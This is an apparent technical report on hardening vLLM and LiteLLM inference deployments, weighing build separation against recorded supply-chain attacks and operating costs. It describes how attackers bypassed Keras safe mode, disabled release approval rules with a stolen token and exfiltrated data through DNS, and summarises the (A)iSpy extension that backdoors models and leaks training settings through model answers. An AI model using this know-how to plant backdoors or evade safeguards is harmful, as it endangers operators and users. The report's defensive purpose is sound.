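vLLM plugins run with all the server's permissions, and the operator can limit which ones load by listing them in `VLLM_PLUGINS`. Endpoint plugins, which add web addresses to the server, are safer by default because they load only if they are on that list. Once loaded, an endpoint plugin can take over one of vLLM's own addresses without warning. Some endpoint plugins have a second part that runs in the model's worker processes, and the vLLM project advises reviewing both parts.

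Adapters and new weights change the model's behaviour, even if they contain no code. vLLM can load an adapter through a request only if `--enable-lora` and `VLLM_ALLOW_RUNTIME_LORA_UPDATING=True` are both set, and both are off by default. If a service needs this feature, the proxy should let only administrators use it. vLLM also has an `/update_weights` endpoint, meant for reinforcement learning, that can replace the model's weights while the server runs. The API key doesn't protect this endpoint, so the proxy must block it.

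Kernels that FlashInfer downloads at start-up also bypass approval, so production servers should keep `FLASHINFER_NO_DOWNLOAD` set.

vLLM's optional Python tool goes furthest, since it runs code that the model writes during a conversation. It uses a separate Docker container, but that container can reach internal services by default. A user could try to steer the model into writing code that attacks them. vLLM calls the tool a reference implementation and suggests that production services build a more strictly isolated one. It should run on machines that hold no weights or serving credentials.

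### How well safe loading options work

An operator might hope that a safe file format or loading option makes some of these restrictions unnecessary. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) examined five machine-learning frameworks and five model-sharing sites. Two tools, Keras and Skops (a format for scikit-learn models), could load a complete model and advertised a secure way to do so. Hugging Face was the only site that documented security scans of uploaded models.

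The researchers read the source code of Keras and Skops and found six previously unknown vulnerabilities, three in each. All six let a malicious model file run code on the machine that loaded it. Both formats describe the model's structure in JSON, and the loader uses names in the JSON to find Python functions and call them, though many people assume that JSON, a text format for data, can't carry code. In Keras, a file could name a function that starts other programs and present it as a layer of the model.

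Keras's developers responded by accepting only functions from a list of trusted modules, mostly parts of Keras. The researchers got around this by using one of Keras's own functions to turn off its safe mode protection. They also found that Keras silently ignored `safe_mode=True` for an older file format. In Skops, a file could show the user a harmless name for approval and then use a different function. The developers have since fixed all six flaws. Google's security team nevertheless told the researchers that "loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code".

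Several weeks after the vulnerabilities became public, the researchers uploaded an example of each to Hugging Face, with the company's permission. The site labelled three of the six files unsafe. It labelled two Skops files safe because none of its scanners supported the format, and it never gave one Keras file a final label. It also labelled two harmless Keras models unsafe because they contained a type of custom layer that attackers often use. Eleven test files are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that a "safe" label can mean that no scanner could read the file.

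Labels of this kind make people less wary of loading models. The researchers surveyed 53 practitioners who had loaded or shared models. On a scale of one to ten, their average comfort with loading a Keras model rose from 4.5 with safe mode off to 7.8 with it on. The number worried about malicious code fell from 44 to eight, four of whom were security specialists. The sample was small, but the change was large and statistically significant.

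vLLM doesn't use Keras or Skops files, so these particular flaws don't affect it. The broader problem does. A weights-only format such as safetensors removes code from the weight file, but the code for the model's structure still has to come from somewhere. In vLLM, it comes from the vLLM package, a plugin or the model's repository, and the operator has to approve whichever one it is.

Later work by the same group supports enforcing limits outside the framework. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) recorded the system calls that PyTorch, Keras and TensorFlow make while loading or running a model. Normal behaviour was so regular that a list of 4 to 21 permitted actions covered each combination of framework and task. Any other action, such as opening a network connection while loading a local file, counted as suspicious.

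The researchers then loaded 77,974 model files from Hugging Face and flagged 23, or about one in 3,400. They inspected those 23 manually and confirmed that all were malicious. Some opened a remote command line for the attacker. The researchers didn't inspect the unflagged files, so the number of malicious files they missed is unknown. They also had to leave out more than 10,000 files that needed extra software.

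These results suggest that a node can block most system activity without disrupting a model. vLLM would need a longer list of permitted activity because it starts several processes and may compile code, so an operator would have to record that list separately. The published tool is too slow for live monitoring and works better as a scanner. A build team could use it to check each new model by loading the model on an isolated machine before approval, though malware that detects the scanner might stay inactive.

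### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has documented inference nodes that are locked down much more strictly than any of the vLLM arrangements. Its *Private Cloud Compute* describes the servers, introduced in 2024, that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. The original nodes use Apple's own chips and a reduced operating system based on iOS and macOS.

Apple left out the remote command line, interactive debugger and general-purpose logging that administrators normally rely on. The nodes also can't switch to Developer Mode. Staff receive only measurements and log entries that Apple has defined and reviewed in advance. An engineer investigating a fault therefore can't log in and inspect the node, even during a serious outage.

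A node runs only code on a list called a trust cache, which Apple signs and approves for that particular node. The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, loads the list, and nobody can change the list while the node is running. Model files get the same protection against changes as the operating system. A package installed on a running node would not be on the list, so its code would not run.

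The nodes also prohibit JIT mappings, areas of memory where a program writes new machine code and then runs it. The Linux storage restrictions don't stop code from running this way. Without JIT mappings, a node can't compile code at start-up, so Apple has to compile all of it beforehand.

Outsiders can check part of this. Apple records a measurement of every software release, similar to a digest, in a public log that Apple can't alter without detection. Before sending a request, the user's device obtains cryptographic proof of the software the node is running. The device encrypts the request so that only nodes running a logged release can read it. In a Kubernetes cluster, by contrast, the company that runs the service also controls the admission check, so the user has to trust the company.

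Apple publishes the software itself within 90 days of adding it to the log, so researchers may see a release only after it has handled users' requests for weeks. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, researchers can run a slightly modified version of the node's software on a Mac, test it and read the source code of some important parts. Apple offers up to $100,000 to anyone who can make a node run code that its proof doesn't cover, and up to $1 million for a remote attack that gains full control. An outside accounting firm, Ernst & Young, also examined Apple's controls over the provisioning system for the period from May 2025 to April 2026, according to Apple's *SOC 3* (2026).

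Users still have to trust Apple a great deal. *OpenPcc* (2026), a proposal for a similar system on ordinary hardware, points out that Apple both runs the service and makes the chip used to verify it. Apple partly addressed this in June 2026, when it extended the system to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that these nodes use Nvidia GPUs and Intel processors. For components that could leak user data if compromised, the proof relies on security hardware from at least two independent vendors. Apple alone still approves the software. It planned to phase in the full protections over the summer, and its announcement doesn't explain how the Nvidia nodes get their compiled kernels.

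Even these nodes have had a flaw in how they accept files. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), an entry in the public vulnerability catalogue, describes a path-handling error that could let an attacker with a privileged network position obtain sensitive information. Cyber Security News reports that a crafted archive could place files in the node's writable storage during start-up, before the normal security services started. Apple has fixed the error. The trust cache controls which programs may run, but a node also has to check the data files it unpacks, including those that arrive before its other protections start.

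## What separation would have stopped in recorded attacks

Recorded attacks offer one way to judge these measures. Which part of a separated design would have stopped or limited an attack usually depends on how the harmful code got in, when it ran and what it could reach. Nobody has rerun the attacks against such a design, however.

### Two attacks before 2026

Pip installed the fake torchtriton package because it gave PyPI's copy priority over the genuine one on PyTorch's own index. PyTorch warned everyone who had used pip to install a nightly version on Linux between 25 and 30 December 2022. The malicious binary ran when a program imported Triton, not during installation. If a team had installed the package in a build environment and copied it to an inference node, the binary would have run on the node and could have read its environment variables and files.

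A build that takes each package from one named index and checks it against a recorded digest would have rejected the fake package. Limits on outbound connections would have stopped the theft only if they covered DNS, the system that looks up a site's network address. The malware hid the stolen data in DNS lookups, which many networks allow even when they block other traffic.

The Ultralytics attack of December 2024 began with a proposed code change whose branch name contained commands. The project's build system ran them, and the attacker used this to add malicious code to two releases while the public source code stayed clean. When a program used the package, the code downloaded and started a cryptocurrency miner. A few days later, the attacker uploaded two more malicious releases with a stolen PyPI token.

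Red Hat's argument for building without a network applies to the first two releases. A provenance check would probably have accepted those two, because the project's own pipeline built them, and rejected the two published with the stolen token. Limits on outbound traffic from an inference node would have blocked the miner's download whichever release was installed. The two LiteLLM attacks of 2026 also differed in this way, with the first relying on stolen credentials and the second on the project's own pipeline.

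### LiteLLM in March 2026

LiteLLM is a gateway as well as a library, and PyTorchKR points out that it keeps all its provider keys in one database.

The attack started with Trivy, the security scanner in LiteLLM's build pipeline. According to Akamai, a group called TeamPCP stole an access token through a badly configured job in Trivy's GitHub repository and used it three weeks later, on 19 March. The compromised Trivy exposed a token for publishing LiteLLM to PyPI. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links the same campaign to attacks on npm, the JavaScript package index, and on Checkmarx KICS, another scanner.

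On 24 March the attacker uploaded LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI, bypassing the project's pipeline. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that they were online for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the exposure at 2 hours 32 minutes, with the first user report arriving after 1 hour 19 minutes.

The download count fits the longer figure of 2 hours 32 minutes better than the 40-minute one. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions, or about 780 a minute over the longer period. Over 40 minutes, the rate would be almost 3,000 a minute, but PyPI puts the normal rate for all versions of LiteLLM at about 1,700. PyPI concludes that 40% to 50% of installs had no fixed version and took the newest release.

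The published accounts also differ on when the code ran. PyPI says it ran on install, while OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), the official advisory, says it ran on import. LiteLLM's list of affected files explains most of the difference. Version 1.82.7 had malicious code in the gateway's main server file, so the code ran when something imported that file. Version 1.82.8 had the same code plus a startup hook, which runs the next time any Python process starts. On most machines that happens within seconds of installation, so a test that installed 1.82.8 but never used it would still have run the malicious code.

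Once running, the malware collected SSH keys, environment variables, database settings, and credentials for Git, Docker and Kubernetes. According to OSV, it requested access tokens from the cloud metadata service and tried to read AWS Secrets Manager, Amazon's store for passwords and keys. To survive a restart, it installed itself as a system service called "System Telemetry Service", and in a Kubernetes cluster it tried to create a new pod. It then contacted an outside server for further instructions.

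The malicious code would have gained far less from a locked-down pod. Without a Kubernetes token it couldn't have created the new pod, and without a route to the metadata service it couldn't have obtained the machine's cloud role. The provider keys would still have been exposed on a gateway, because the gateway needs them to work.

LiteLLM says that users of its official Docker image were unaffected, because the image's build fixes its dependencies and didn't use the compromised packages. People who installed from source on GitHub were also safe. But anyone who built their own image during the attack with an install command that named no version got the malware. A separate build environment didn't protect them, because their builds still picked up new versions automatically. LiteLLM also warns that other packages, such as agent frameworks, could install it as a transitive dependency, so some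 affected teams may never have chosen to use it.

Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, reported in August that the attack may also have exposed credentials from hundreds of thousands of build pipelines. A separated design moves all installation work into such pipelines. If a build worker holds cloud keys or publishing tokens, moving installation there protects the inference nodes but exposes those credentials to the malware.

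For LiteLLM, the useful separation would have been between the scanner and the publishing token, since a scanner has to read the code but never has to publish a release. LiteLLM then separated them as planned. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* also lists a separate repository for releases and signed images.

### LiteLLM in October 2026

None of those changes stopped the second attack. LiteLLM's first reports, written during the investigation, suggested that the attacker had found a GitHub token in the logs of an exposed server. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), the final account, corrects this. The timeline below combines that account with the registry times that PyTorchKR lists.

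| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 May | A configuration file in a public LiteLLM repository exposes the master key to an internal system, the LiteLLM Agent Platform. Staff overwrite the file but never revoke the key. |
| 10 October | The attacker uses the key and finds a GitHub token that belongs to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. |
| 13 October | Somebody registers litellm.dev, which resembles LiteLLM's real address, litellm.ai. |
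| 21 October, 11:39 | LiteLLM's pipeline publishes the malicious version 1.107.0 to PyPI. |
| 11:46 | Malicious images appear on Docker Hub and GitHub's container registry. |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM learns of the attack. |
| 13:23 | The PyPI release is frozen. |
| 13:51 | The images are gone from GitHub's registry. |
| 14:20 | The images are gone from Docker Hub, after LiteLLM has woken the staff with access. |

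The key worked for 136 days after LiteLLM published it by mistake. The Agent Platform was an experimental tool for AI agents that propose code changes on GitHub. To support this, it held a token with all of the owner's permissions, although proposing a change requires very few. GitHub doesn't ask for a second login factor when someone uses this type of token, even for sensitive settings.

The attacker used the owner's token to run build jobs that copied out the secrets they could read, including two engineers' GitHub tokens. *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain* (Zanki, 2026) also dates these jobs to 11 days before the release. LiteLLM could have caught the attack then, since a build job that reads every secret in a repository is unusual.

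The attacker then tried to make the release repository build from a different, malicious repository. The release repository's approval rules blocked the change, so the attacker used the owner's token to turn them off. A release normally also needed approval from a special account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. LiteLLM had relaxed that requirement a few days earlier to get fixes out faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release, and the attacker had tokens for two. Wang adds that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the requirement anyway.

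Testing and release were in separate repositories, but the owner's token could change the rules for both. An operator's approval check therefore needs separate administrators as well as a separate login.

*Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) reports that all seven of the release's wheels placed three extra files among the installed packages. One was a startup hook that ran a credential stealer. Another was a `sitecustomize` module that started a background process, which reran the stealer every hour and downloaded and ran new code. Python runs both of these files at startup, so PyTorchKR advises victims to delete the files before running pip.

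The stealer looked for much the same credentials as in March, along with browser passwords and the settings of AI coding tools. It also read the environment variables of every process it had permission to inspect, and the provider keys in the gateway's database. Model weights aren't on the published lists, but an attacker who can send new code every hour can look for them later.

The official image, which had kept its users safe in March, was one of the sources of the malware in October. Dholakia mentions that LiteLLM had made its release tags on Docker Hub immutable, which protects people who already run an old version. It couldn't protect people who pulled a new tag such as v1.107.0, or "latest", which is meant to change.

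The malicious release also had a valid signature. Provenance might have revealed the foreign repository, but probably only if the attestation listed every input, because the release job ran in LiteLLM's usual release repository.

Three other checks in the build environment would probably have caught the release. The first compares startup hooks with an approved list. It would also have rejected 1.82.8 in March, but not 1.82.7, which had no hook. The comparison script should use a Python interpreter outside the environment it inspects. Otherwise, the malware will start before the script and could hide its own files.

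Building LiteLLM from source would also have kept the malware out. Singh found that neither the public commits nor the source distribution on PyPI contained the malicious folder, so an operator who compiled from either one would have got a clean package or a failed build. This was unusually lucky, because the attacker put the malware only in the wheels and could have put it in the source distribution as well.

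The third check is to compare a release with its tag. The code tagged v1.107.0 on GitHub had the version number 1.108.0, and the published source distribution matched a later commit. A script can detect that mismatch without having to recognize malware. Honest projects sometimes make similar mistakes, so an operator would also get some false alarms.

### A one-day wait

Version 1.107.0 was on PyPI for 1 hour 43 minutes and on Docker Hub for 2 hours 33 minutes. The March versions were available for 2 hours 32 minutes, by PyPI's figure. An installer that ignored anything less than 24 hours old, or even less than four hours old, would have skipped all of them because they were removed before reaching that age.

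The March attackers compromised Telnyx, a package for a telephone service, three days after LiteLLM. The same one-day wait would have blocked the malicious versions, which PyPI quarantined after 3 hours 42 minutes. The four Ultralytics releases also stayed up for less than a day each. The false torchtriton package stayed up for about five days, so a one-day wait would have blocked only the earliest installs.

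A waiting period can be enforced only with a separate build environment. Suppose a service has 200 servers that each restart once a week, at random times, and install the newest LiteLLM at every restart. The October release was on PyPI for 103 of the 10,080 minutes in a week. An average of about two servers (200 × 103 / 10,080) would have installed the malware, and the chance of at least one infection would have been about 87%.

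Suppose the service instead builds one image a week and copies it to all 200 servers. The chance that the build falls in the same 103 minutes is about 1%, but if it does, all 200 servers get the malware, so the average is still two infected servers. Moving installation to a build machine therefore makes an infection much less likely, but an infection that does happen reaches many more servers. The move lowers the average only if the build also waits before using new releases, pins versions or checks the packages it downloads, which is much easier to do on one build machine than on 200 servers.

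A day of testing gives an image the same protection as a delay set in pip, provided somebody checks before approval that every package in the image is still available upstream. Without that check, the build may keep a malicious wheel that PyPI has already withdrawn. Pip's setting doesn't apply to prebuilt container images, so an operator who uses LiteLLM's image needs to enforce the delay in the internal registry.

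Pinning a version number without its digest leaves a smaller gap. A publisher can add files to an existing release, and pip may prefer a newly added wheel if it suits the machine better. An attacker with a stolen token could have used this to poison a version that users had trusted for years. PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to PyPI's Seth Larson, quoted in Willison (2026). Larson knew of no attack that had used this method.

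Both LiteLLM attacks were noisy, which probably helped people find them within hours. A wait does much less against dormant malware, as GitHub acknowledges.

### Outbound limits once the code was running

If the malicious code had reached a server anyway, it would then have tried to send the stolen data out. In March it sent data to models.litellm.cloud, and in October to www.litellm.dev, neither of which belongs to LiteLLM. A rule that permits connections only to named services would have blocked both, while a person reading a list of connections might easily have let them through.

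The October background process needed two further connections, one to read the address of the attacker's server from a file on GitHub and one to fetch code from that server. A gateway that allowed only individually named sites, including GitHub for some other reason, would have allowed the first connection and blocked the second.

Most model providers store files or conversations for their customers, so an intruder on a gateway could send stolen keys to their own account at a permitted provider. The 2026 malware didn't do this, but a rule based on addresses wouldn't block it, because the traffic would go to the same addresses as ordinary requests. An operator can reduce the risk by sending provider traffic through a proxy that adds the organisation's own key to every request and rejects requests that carry any other key.

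The limits don't stop the code from reading data. In October it could still have copied the provider keys from the gateway's database, then failed to send them. The gateway needs its database connection, so the limits would have left it open. The operator should still replace the keys. The malware encrypted what it sent, and PyTorchKR notes that a recording of the traffic can't reveal its contents. A log of blocked connections is better evidence because it shows that nothing left by that route.

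Build workers need the same limits, because a startup hook runs there as soon as anything starts Python after the installation.

### A malicious extension inside the runtime

(A)iSpy, a malicious ONNX Runtime extension that Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues built, is a laboratory demonstration rather than a recorded attack. It is the hardest case here because it does only what a server already does. In their scenario, the victim installs a package with a name such as onnx-accelerator, hoping to speed up a model, or an attacker takes over a real package.

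Rahaman and colleagues concentrate on training. One of their attacks helps someone plant a backdoor in a model, which normally requires altering 5% to 10% of the training data. The extension recognises a marked example and amplifies its effect, so one altered example was enough for the backdoor to work more than 97% of the time on three image datasets. Their other main attack leaks training settings such as the learning rate and batch size. They recovered these settings with no bit errors in 19 combinations of model and dataset.

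A node that only serves a model isn't directly exposed to either attack, but it can receive a model that was trained on an infected machine. That model can then leak the recipe as ordinary English words in its answers to particular questions. Rahaman and colleagues designed the extension this way because opening a connection or starting a program would alert network and process monitoring. Outbound limits can't stop the leak, because blocking the model's answers would shut down the service.

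The paper also describes an extension that changes the scores of a clean model while the model answers requests. How much the extension can do depends on the runtime. ONNX Runtime gives extensions the widest access during training, while a TensorRT plugin receives only the inputs of its own operation. This limits a plugin confined to TensorRT's interface, but it limits a Python package less, because the package shares a process with the rest of the server and can read the server's memory by other means.

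A separated design still offers some protection. An attacker with a lookalike package needs someone to install it, and engineers can't install one on a node without an installer. They have to request it in the build environment, where a new package that runs inside the model's calculations ought to get a careful review. The build team can also run the same inputs with and without the extension on one GPU type and compare the answers. This would reveal a general change in the scores, but not a change that depends on a trigger nobody tried. If the attacker has taken over an extension the organisation already uses, review is less likely to help, and the damage may show up only in the model's behaviour.

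The training machines need the same separation as the inference nodes, because weights from an infected training run are an artifact like any other.

### Attacks against measures

These attacks did not need compilers or installers on the node, because the malicious code arrived ready to run. But a node that never installs anything can run a fixed, approved image and operate without internet access. These two measures would have stopped or limited every attack except (A)iSpy.

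Not installing a package works even better. In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of Mistral AI's Python package that ran when a program imported it. LiteLLM was unaffected because it calls Mistral's service directly and doesn't install the package.

In the table, R marks a result reported in a published account of the attack, and I marks an inference from the facts above. The column on older versions assumes that the operator had pinned a clean version before the attack.

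| Attack | Older version fixed in advance | One-day wait | Building from public source | Outbound limits on the node | No compilers or installers on the node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, 2022 | Stops it (I) | Blocks only the earliest installs (I) | Stops it, if the build uses Triton's own repository (I) | Stop the theft if they cover DNS (I) | No effect alone (I) |
| Ultralytics, 2024, first two releases | Stops it (I) | Stops it (I) | Stops it (I) | Stop the miner's download (I) | No effect alone (I) |
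| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Stops it (R) | Stops it (I) | Stops it (R) | Stop the theft, but not the reading of keys (I) | No effect alone (I) |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Stops it (R) | Stops it, if the rule covers images too (I) | Stops it (I) | Stop the theft and the hourly downloads, but not the reading of keys (I) | No effect alone (I) |
| (A)iSpy, 2026, laboratory | Stops only a later takeover of a clean extension (I) | Helps only if someone finds it within a day (I) | No effect (R) | No effect (R) | Forces a new extension through the build, where a reviewer may catch it (I) |

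## What separation costs to operate

A separate build environment needs its own machines, storage and tests, and it delays every change. But it saves servers from compiling each time they start. Whether the time saved justifies the overhead depends mainly on how many replicas run each build and how long that build stays in service.

### Image size

In the vLLM forum thread *Current vLLM docker image size is 12.64Gb, how to reduce it?*, a user asked for a version of the official image without the parts production doesn't need. The forum's automated assistant estimated that an A100-only image might take 6 to 8 GB, but nobody in the thread built one. In *Why using devel image to build final vLLM docker image?*, another user tried one suggested way of shrinking the image and saved only about 100 MB.

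Larger reductions are possible. The software company SUSE rebuilds vLLM on its own minimal base, and the catalogue page for one of these images, Rancher's *vllm-openai:0.13.0-5.3*, lists a size of 5.7 GB. This is only roughly comparable with 12.64 GB, because registries often list the compressed size and Docker lists the unpacked size. For SGLang, ishandhanani (2025) split the Dockerfile into stages and measured both images the same way. The image with build tools was 39.3 GB and the runtime image was 20 GB.

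Installing SGLang with pip instead of using an image still requires build tools. SGLang's installation guide lists nvcc, a C compiler and header files as prerequisites.

Precompiled kernels take up some of the space that separation saves. In vLLM's pull request 26443, a maintainer put the size of FlashInfer's at about 1 GB. The flashinfer-cubin package accounts for a modest part of that, at 295.2 MB for version 0.6.8rc1. vLLM's official image already includes these kernels. According to haitwang-cloud (2026), in *[CI]: remove unused FLASHINFER_AOT_COMPILE build argument*, its Dockerfile always installs both FlashInfer packages. Since the image also contains the compilers, separation only makes it smaller.

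An image's size matters most when a node doesn't have the image yet. *The Lazy Pod That Lies* (2026) measured the time from creating a pod to its first prediction. It was 24.5 seconds with a 2 GB image, 72.4 seconds with 14 GB and 573 seconds with 140 GB, so each extra gigabyte added about four seconds. With the image already on the node, a start took about 11 seconds at every size.

At that rate, 1 GB of FlashInfer kernels adds four seconds to the first start on a new node and nothing to later starts. Leaving the kernels out means downloading and compiling them at start-up, which can add several minutes on Hopper (the H100's generation) and newer GPUs, according to vLLM's installation guide.

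A faster network may not speed up pulling large images much. *Bounded-Memory Parallel Image Pulling for Large Container Images* (2026) attributes most of the delay to reassembling and unpacking the layers, and cites a finding that pulling a large image can take more than 75% of a pod's start-up time. In one of its tests, pulling a 31.4 GiB image used up a node's 7.6 GiB of memory, and Linux killed the container runtime. Most GPU servers have far more memory than that, so a large image usually just delays start-up.

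Lazy pulling avoids much of the wait by starting the container before the whole image has arrived and fetching each file when the server reads it. *The Lazy Pod That Lies* found that an image containing the weights of Mistral-7B, a small language model, started in 12.5 to 16.7 seconds this way, against about 111 seconds for an ordinary pull. But the running server still depends on the registry, so if the registry fails, a request that needs a file for the first time can fail too.

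### Start-up time

Kabakibo and colleagues provide the best measurements of vLLM's own start-up, which exclude the time to download the container. Llama 3.2 3B took 20.3 seconds to become ready on an H100. Across the models they tested, reusing saved compiler output cut the time spent in Inductor during start-up from 11–21 seconds to 3–6 seconds.

That saves much less time than avoiding nvcc compilation of FlashInfer or DeepGEMM kernels, which can take minutes. An operator who keeps only the torch.compile cache therefore misses most of the possible gain on recent GPUs.

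Most of the start-up work ran on the CPU, usually with one core fully busy and the others mostly idle. Replacing an L40S with the faster H100 made almost no difference to start-up time except when recording CUDA graphs, so a more expensive GPU waits about as long as a cheaper one.

These figures also go out of date quickly. Start-up times for one model varied more than fourfold across nine vLLM versions, and halved between versions 0.9 and 0.10. Upgrading vLLM can change the start-up time more than using a torch.compile cache does.

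Slow starts do the most harm when demand rises suddenly. In the public request traces that Kabakibo and colleagues examined, the peak rate was 2 to 20 times the average, so a service that adds replicas on demand must start many when it is busiest. If a peak lasts ten minutes and a new replica spends the first four compiling, it misses 40% of the peak. A replica that loads finished kernels also starts more predictably, since it doesn't depend on a download from a kernel server or on how busy the node's processor is.

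Startup can still be slow when compiled kernels are already saved. *Foundry* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured vLLM's startup time with the torch.compile cache already filled, excluding weight loading and Python startup. Qwen3-14B still took 36 to 48 seconds, and Qwen3-235B-A22B took 650 seconds on eight H200s. vLLM spent most of that time recording CUDA graphs, one for each batch size from 1 to 512. Kabakibo and colleagues recorded graphs for 60 batch sizes for Llama 2 7B in 1.8 seconds, so an operator can save a good deal of time by recording fewer sizes.

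Foundry records the graphs once, offline, on a single GPU and saves them with the kernels and memory layout they need. Loading the result took 1.7 to 1.8 seconds for the 14-billion-parameter model and 3.9 seconds for the largest, and the servers generated the same tokens as before at the same speed. The saved archives were 1.1 GB and 2.2 GB, and the larger one included 1.4 GB of kernel binaries, so it needs the same signing and read-only storage as a compile cache. The vLLM integration is a prototype that inserts its own library between each worker process and the GPU driver, and few operators would want to maintain that themselves.

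### Building and testing

vLLM's own test system gives an upper limit for what this work can cost. According to Luu, it ran 13 million job minutes in June 2026. That equals about 300 machines working all month, or 113 machine-hours for each change merged. The project has to cover hundreds of models and many kinds of hardware, and partner organisations supply much of the equipment. An organisation with three models on two GPU types needs a tiny fraction of it.

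Some of vLLM's ways of saving money also suit a small build environment. A shared compiler cache lets builds skip compiling unchanged code. All builders can read the cache, but only those working on the main branch can write to it, which stops a proposed change from inserting code there. An H200 GPU can run seven small tests at once, each on its own 18 GB slice. The machines that vLLM rents by the hour start when a job is waiting, run that one job and shut down. vLLM does this to avoid paying for idle machines, but it also gives each job the fresh worker that a secure build needs.

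A team that has changed only Python code can skip compilation by setting `VLLM_USE_PRECOMPILED=1`, which takes the compiled libraries from one of vLLM's nightly wheels. The team then relies on vLLM's build machines for those libraries, as it would with any official wheel, and should record the wheel's digest. bbartels estimated that vLLM's own image build would also be three to five minutes shorter if it no longer compiled one communication library from source.

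Testing is harder to cut back, because a build can succeed and still work badly on one type of GPU. vLLM 0.20.0 passed the project's tests before its release in May 2026, but needed two emergency patches within days. One fault broke the model gpt-oss when it ran across several Blackwell GPUs (the B200's generation), and the other sharply slowed DeepSeek V4 on the GB200. Nobody had run those models end to end on that hardware before the release. vLLM now tests 17 combinations of model and hardware every night for speed and accuracy.

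Red Hat found a similar fault in a dependency, FlashInfer. According to a ticket the company marked critical, FlashInfer lacks an operation for Hopper GPUs if the build leaves out one setting. A test on an A100 would not have revealed the problem.

Upstream projects don't test every variant they publish. FlashInfer offers packages for CUDA 13.4 but runs its GPU tests only on CUDA 12.9 and 13.0, so an operator who chooses 13.4 has to do more of the testing. SGLang no longer publishes CUDA 12 images, which reduces its own work but leaves operators who still need CUDA 12 to build their own images or stay on an old version.

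### An example fleet

The following calculation uses assumed inputs. A service has 200 replicas with eight GPUs each, and every replica starts three times a day. Compiling at each start takes four minutes, while loading saved output instead takes 15 seconds. Each release needs 30 variants, and each variant takes 20 minutes to build and test on eight GPUs.

Compiling at every start uses 200 × 8 × 3 × 4 = 19,200 GPU-minutes, or 320 GPU-hours, a day. Loading saved output instead uses 20 GPU-hours a day, a saving of 300. The build uses 30 × 8 × 20 = 4,800 GPU-minutes, or 80 GPU-hours, per release, so separation recovers that time in a little over six hours.

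With 10 replicas, compiling on the nodes uses 16 GPU-hours a day and loading uses one. The build for each release still takes 80 GPU-hours, because the number of variants doesn't depend on the number of replicas. Loading saves 15 GPU-hours a day, so it takes more than five days to make up for a build. Separation therefore uses less GPU time than compiling on the nodes if the service releases every two weeks, but about five times as much if it releases every day.

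A cache kept on each node changes the result. Suppose each replica always restarts on the same node and compiles only the first time it starts a new release. The table gives the total GPU-hours over 14 days.

| Arrangement | 200 replicas, one release | 200 replicas, daily releases | 10 replicas, one release | 10 replicas, daily releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compile at every start | 4,480 | 4,480 | 224 | 224 |
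| Compile once per release on each node | 380 | 1,680 | 19 | 84 |
| Build all 30 variants in advance | 360 | 1,400 | 94 | 1,134 |

Building in advance uses only slightly less GPU time than caching on each node for the large fleet, and much more for the small fleet. Saving GPU time is therefore a good reason not to compile at every start but a weak reason to build in a separate environment. The main reason to choose separation over a node cache has to be security, since a node cache leaves compilers and writable code on every machine. A node cache also doesn't help a replica that starts on a new node.

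The number of variants also has a large effect. Few services with 10 replicas need 30 variants. With two variants, the build takes 5.3 GPU-hours per release, about the same as the five extra GPU-hours that filling the node caches would take.

The compile time matters just as much. If a model needs only torch.compile, and saved output shortens each start by 15 seconds, the large fleet saves 20 GPU-hours a day instead of 300. It then takes four days to save as much GPU time as building 30 variants uses.

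All of these amounts are small compared with the fleet's total capacity. The 200 replicas provide 38,400 GPU-hours a day, and compiling at every start uses about 0.8% of that capacity. Many operators will care more about slow starts during busy periods and the engineering time needed to maintain the build than about the GPU-hours.

### Delay before a fix or a new model

An engineer who can install packages on a running node can apply a security fix in minutes. A separate build environment takes longer, even without a waiting period for new releases. In the example fleet, one eight-GPU build machine would need ten hours to produce 30 variants. Ten machines would need one hour, but they have to be free when the fix arrives. With ten machines, if the image build then takes half an hour, further tests two hours, and approval and rollout another hour, the fix reaches the whole fleet after about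 four and a half hours.

The operator can shorten the delay by building for internet-facing servers first. A reverse proxy can sometimes block the vulnerable feature in the meantime.

The fix also has to be available in a form the team can use. vLLM publishes a release every two weeks, and a compiled wheel an hour or two after each change is merged. The wheel lets a team get a fix without waiting for the next release, but it also includes every other change since the last release, which at 64 changes a day is nearly 450 after a week. It is usually safer for the team to apply only the fix to the version already in production. If the fix changes only Python code, the team can reuse the existing compiled libraries.

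Buying a rebuilt image passes this work to a vendor, along with control over when it happens. In April 2026, Rancher's page for SUSE's vLLM 0.13.0 image listed one critical and 20 high-severity vulnerabilities, all of which had been fixed in newer versions of the affected software. The critical one was in vLLM itself, which had fixed it in version 0.14.1. A list like this is normal for an old image, because an image's contents don't change once it is built. The image's signature remains valid even when the software is out of date, so an operator has to check how soon the vendor publishes a replacement.

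New models can take longer than fixes because they often need a newer inference server, which may need new packages. Red Hat's *builder*, a ticket in the company's issue tracker, is a request to add one such package, FlashInfer, to the build pipeline. The request was necessary because a planned version of Red Hat's inference server would use vLLM 0.11.1, which required FlashInfer. The form had fields for the exact version, the reason and acceptance tests, whereas installing the package on an ordinary server takes one pip command.

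This delay is partly intentional, because it gives somebody a chance to look at a new supplier before its code runs. But if a team waits weeks for routine packages, its engineers will look for ways to bypass the build. An operator should measure how long ordinary requests take and treat a growing queue as a security problem.

### Debugging without tools

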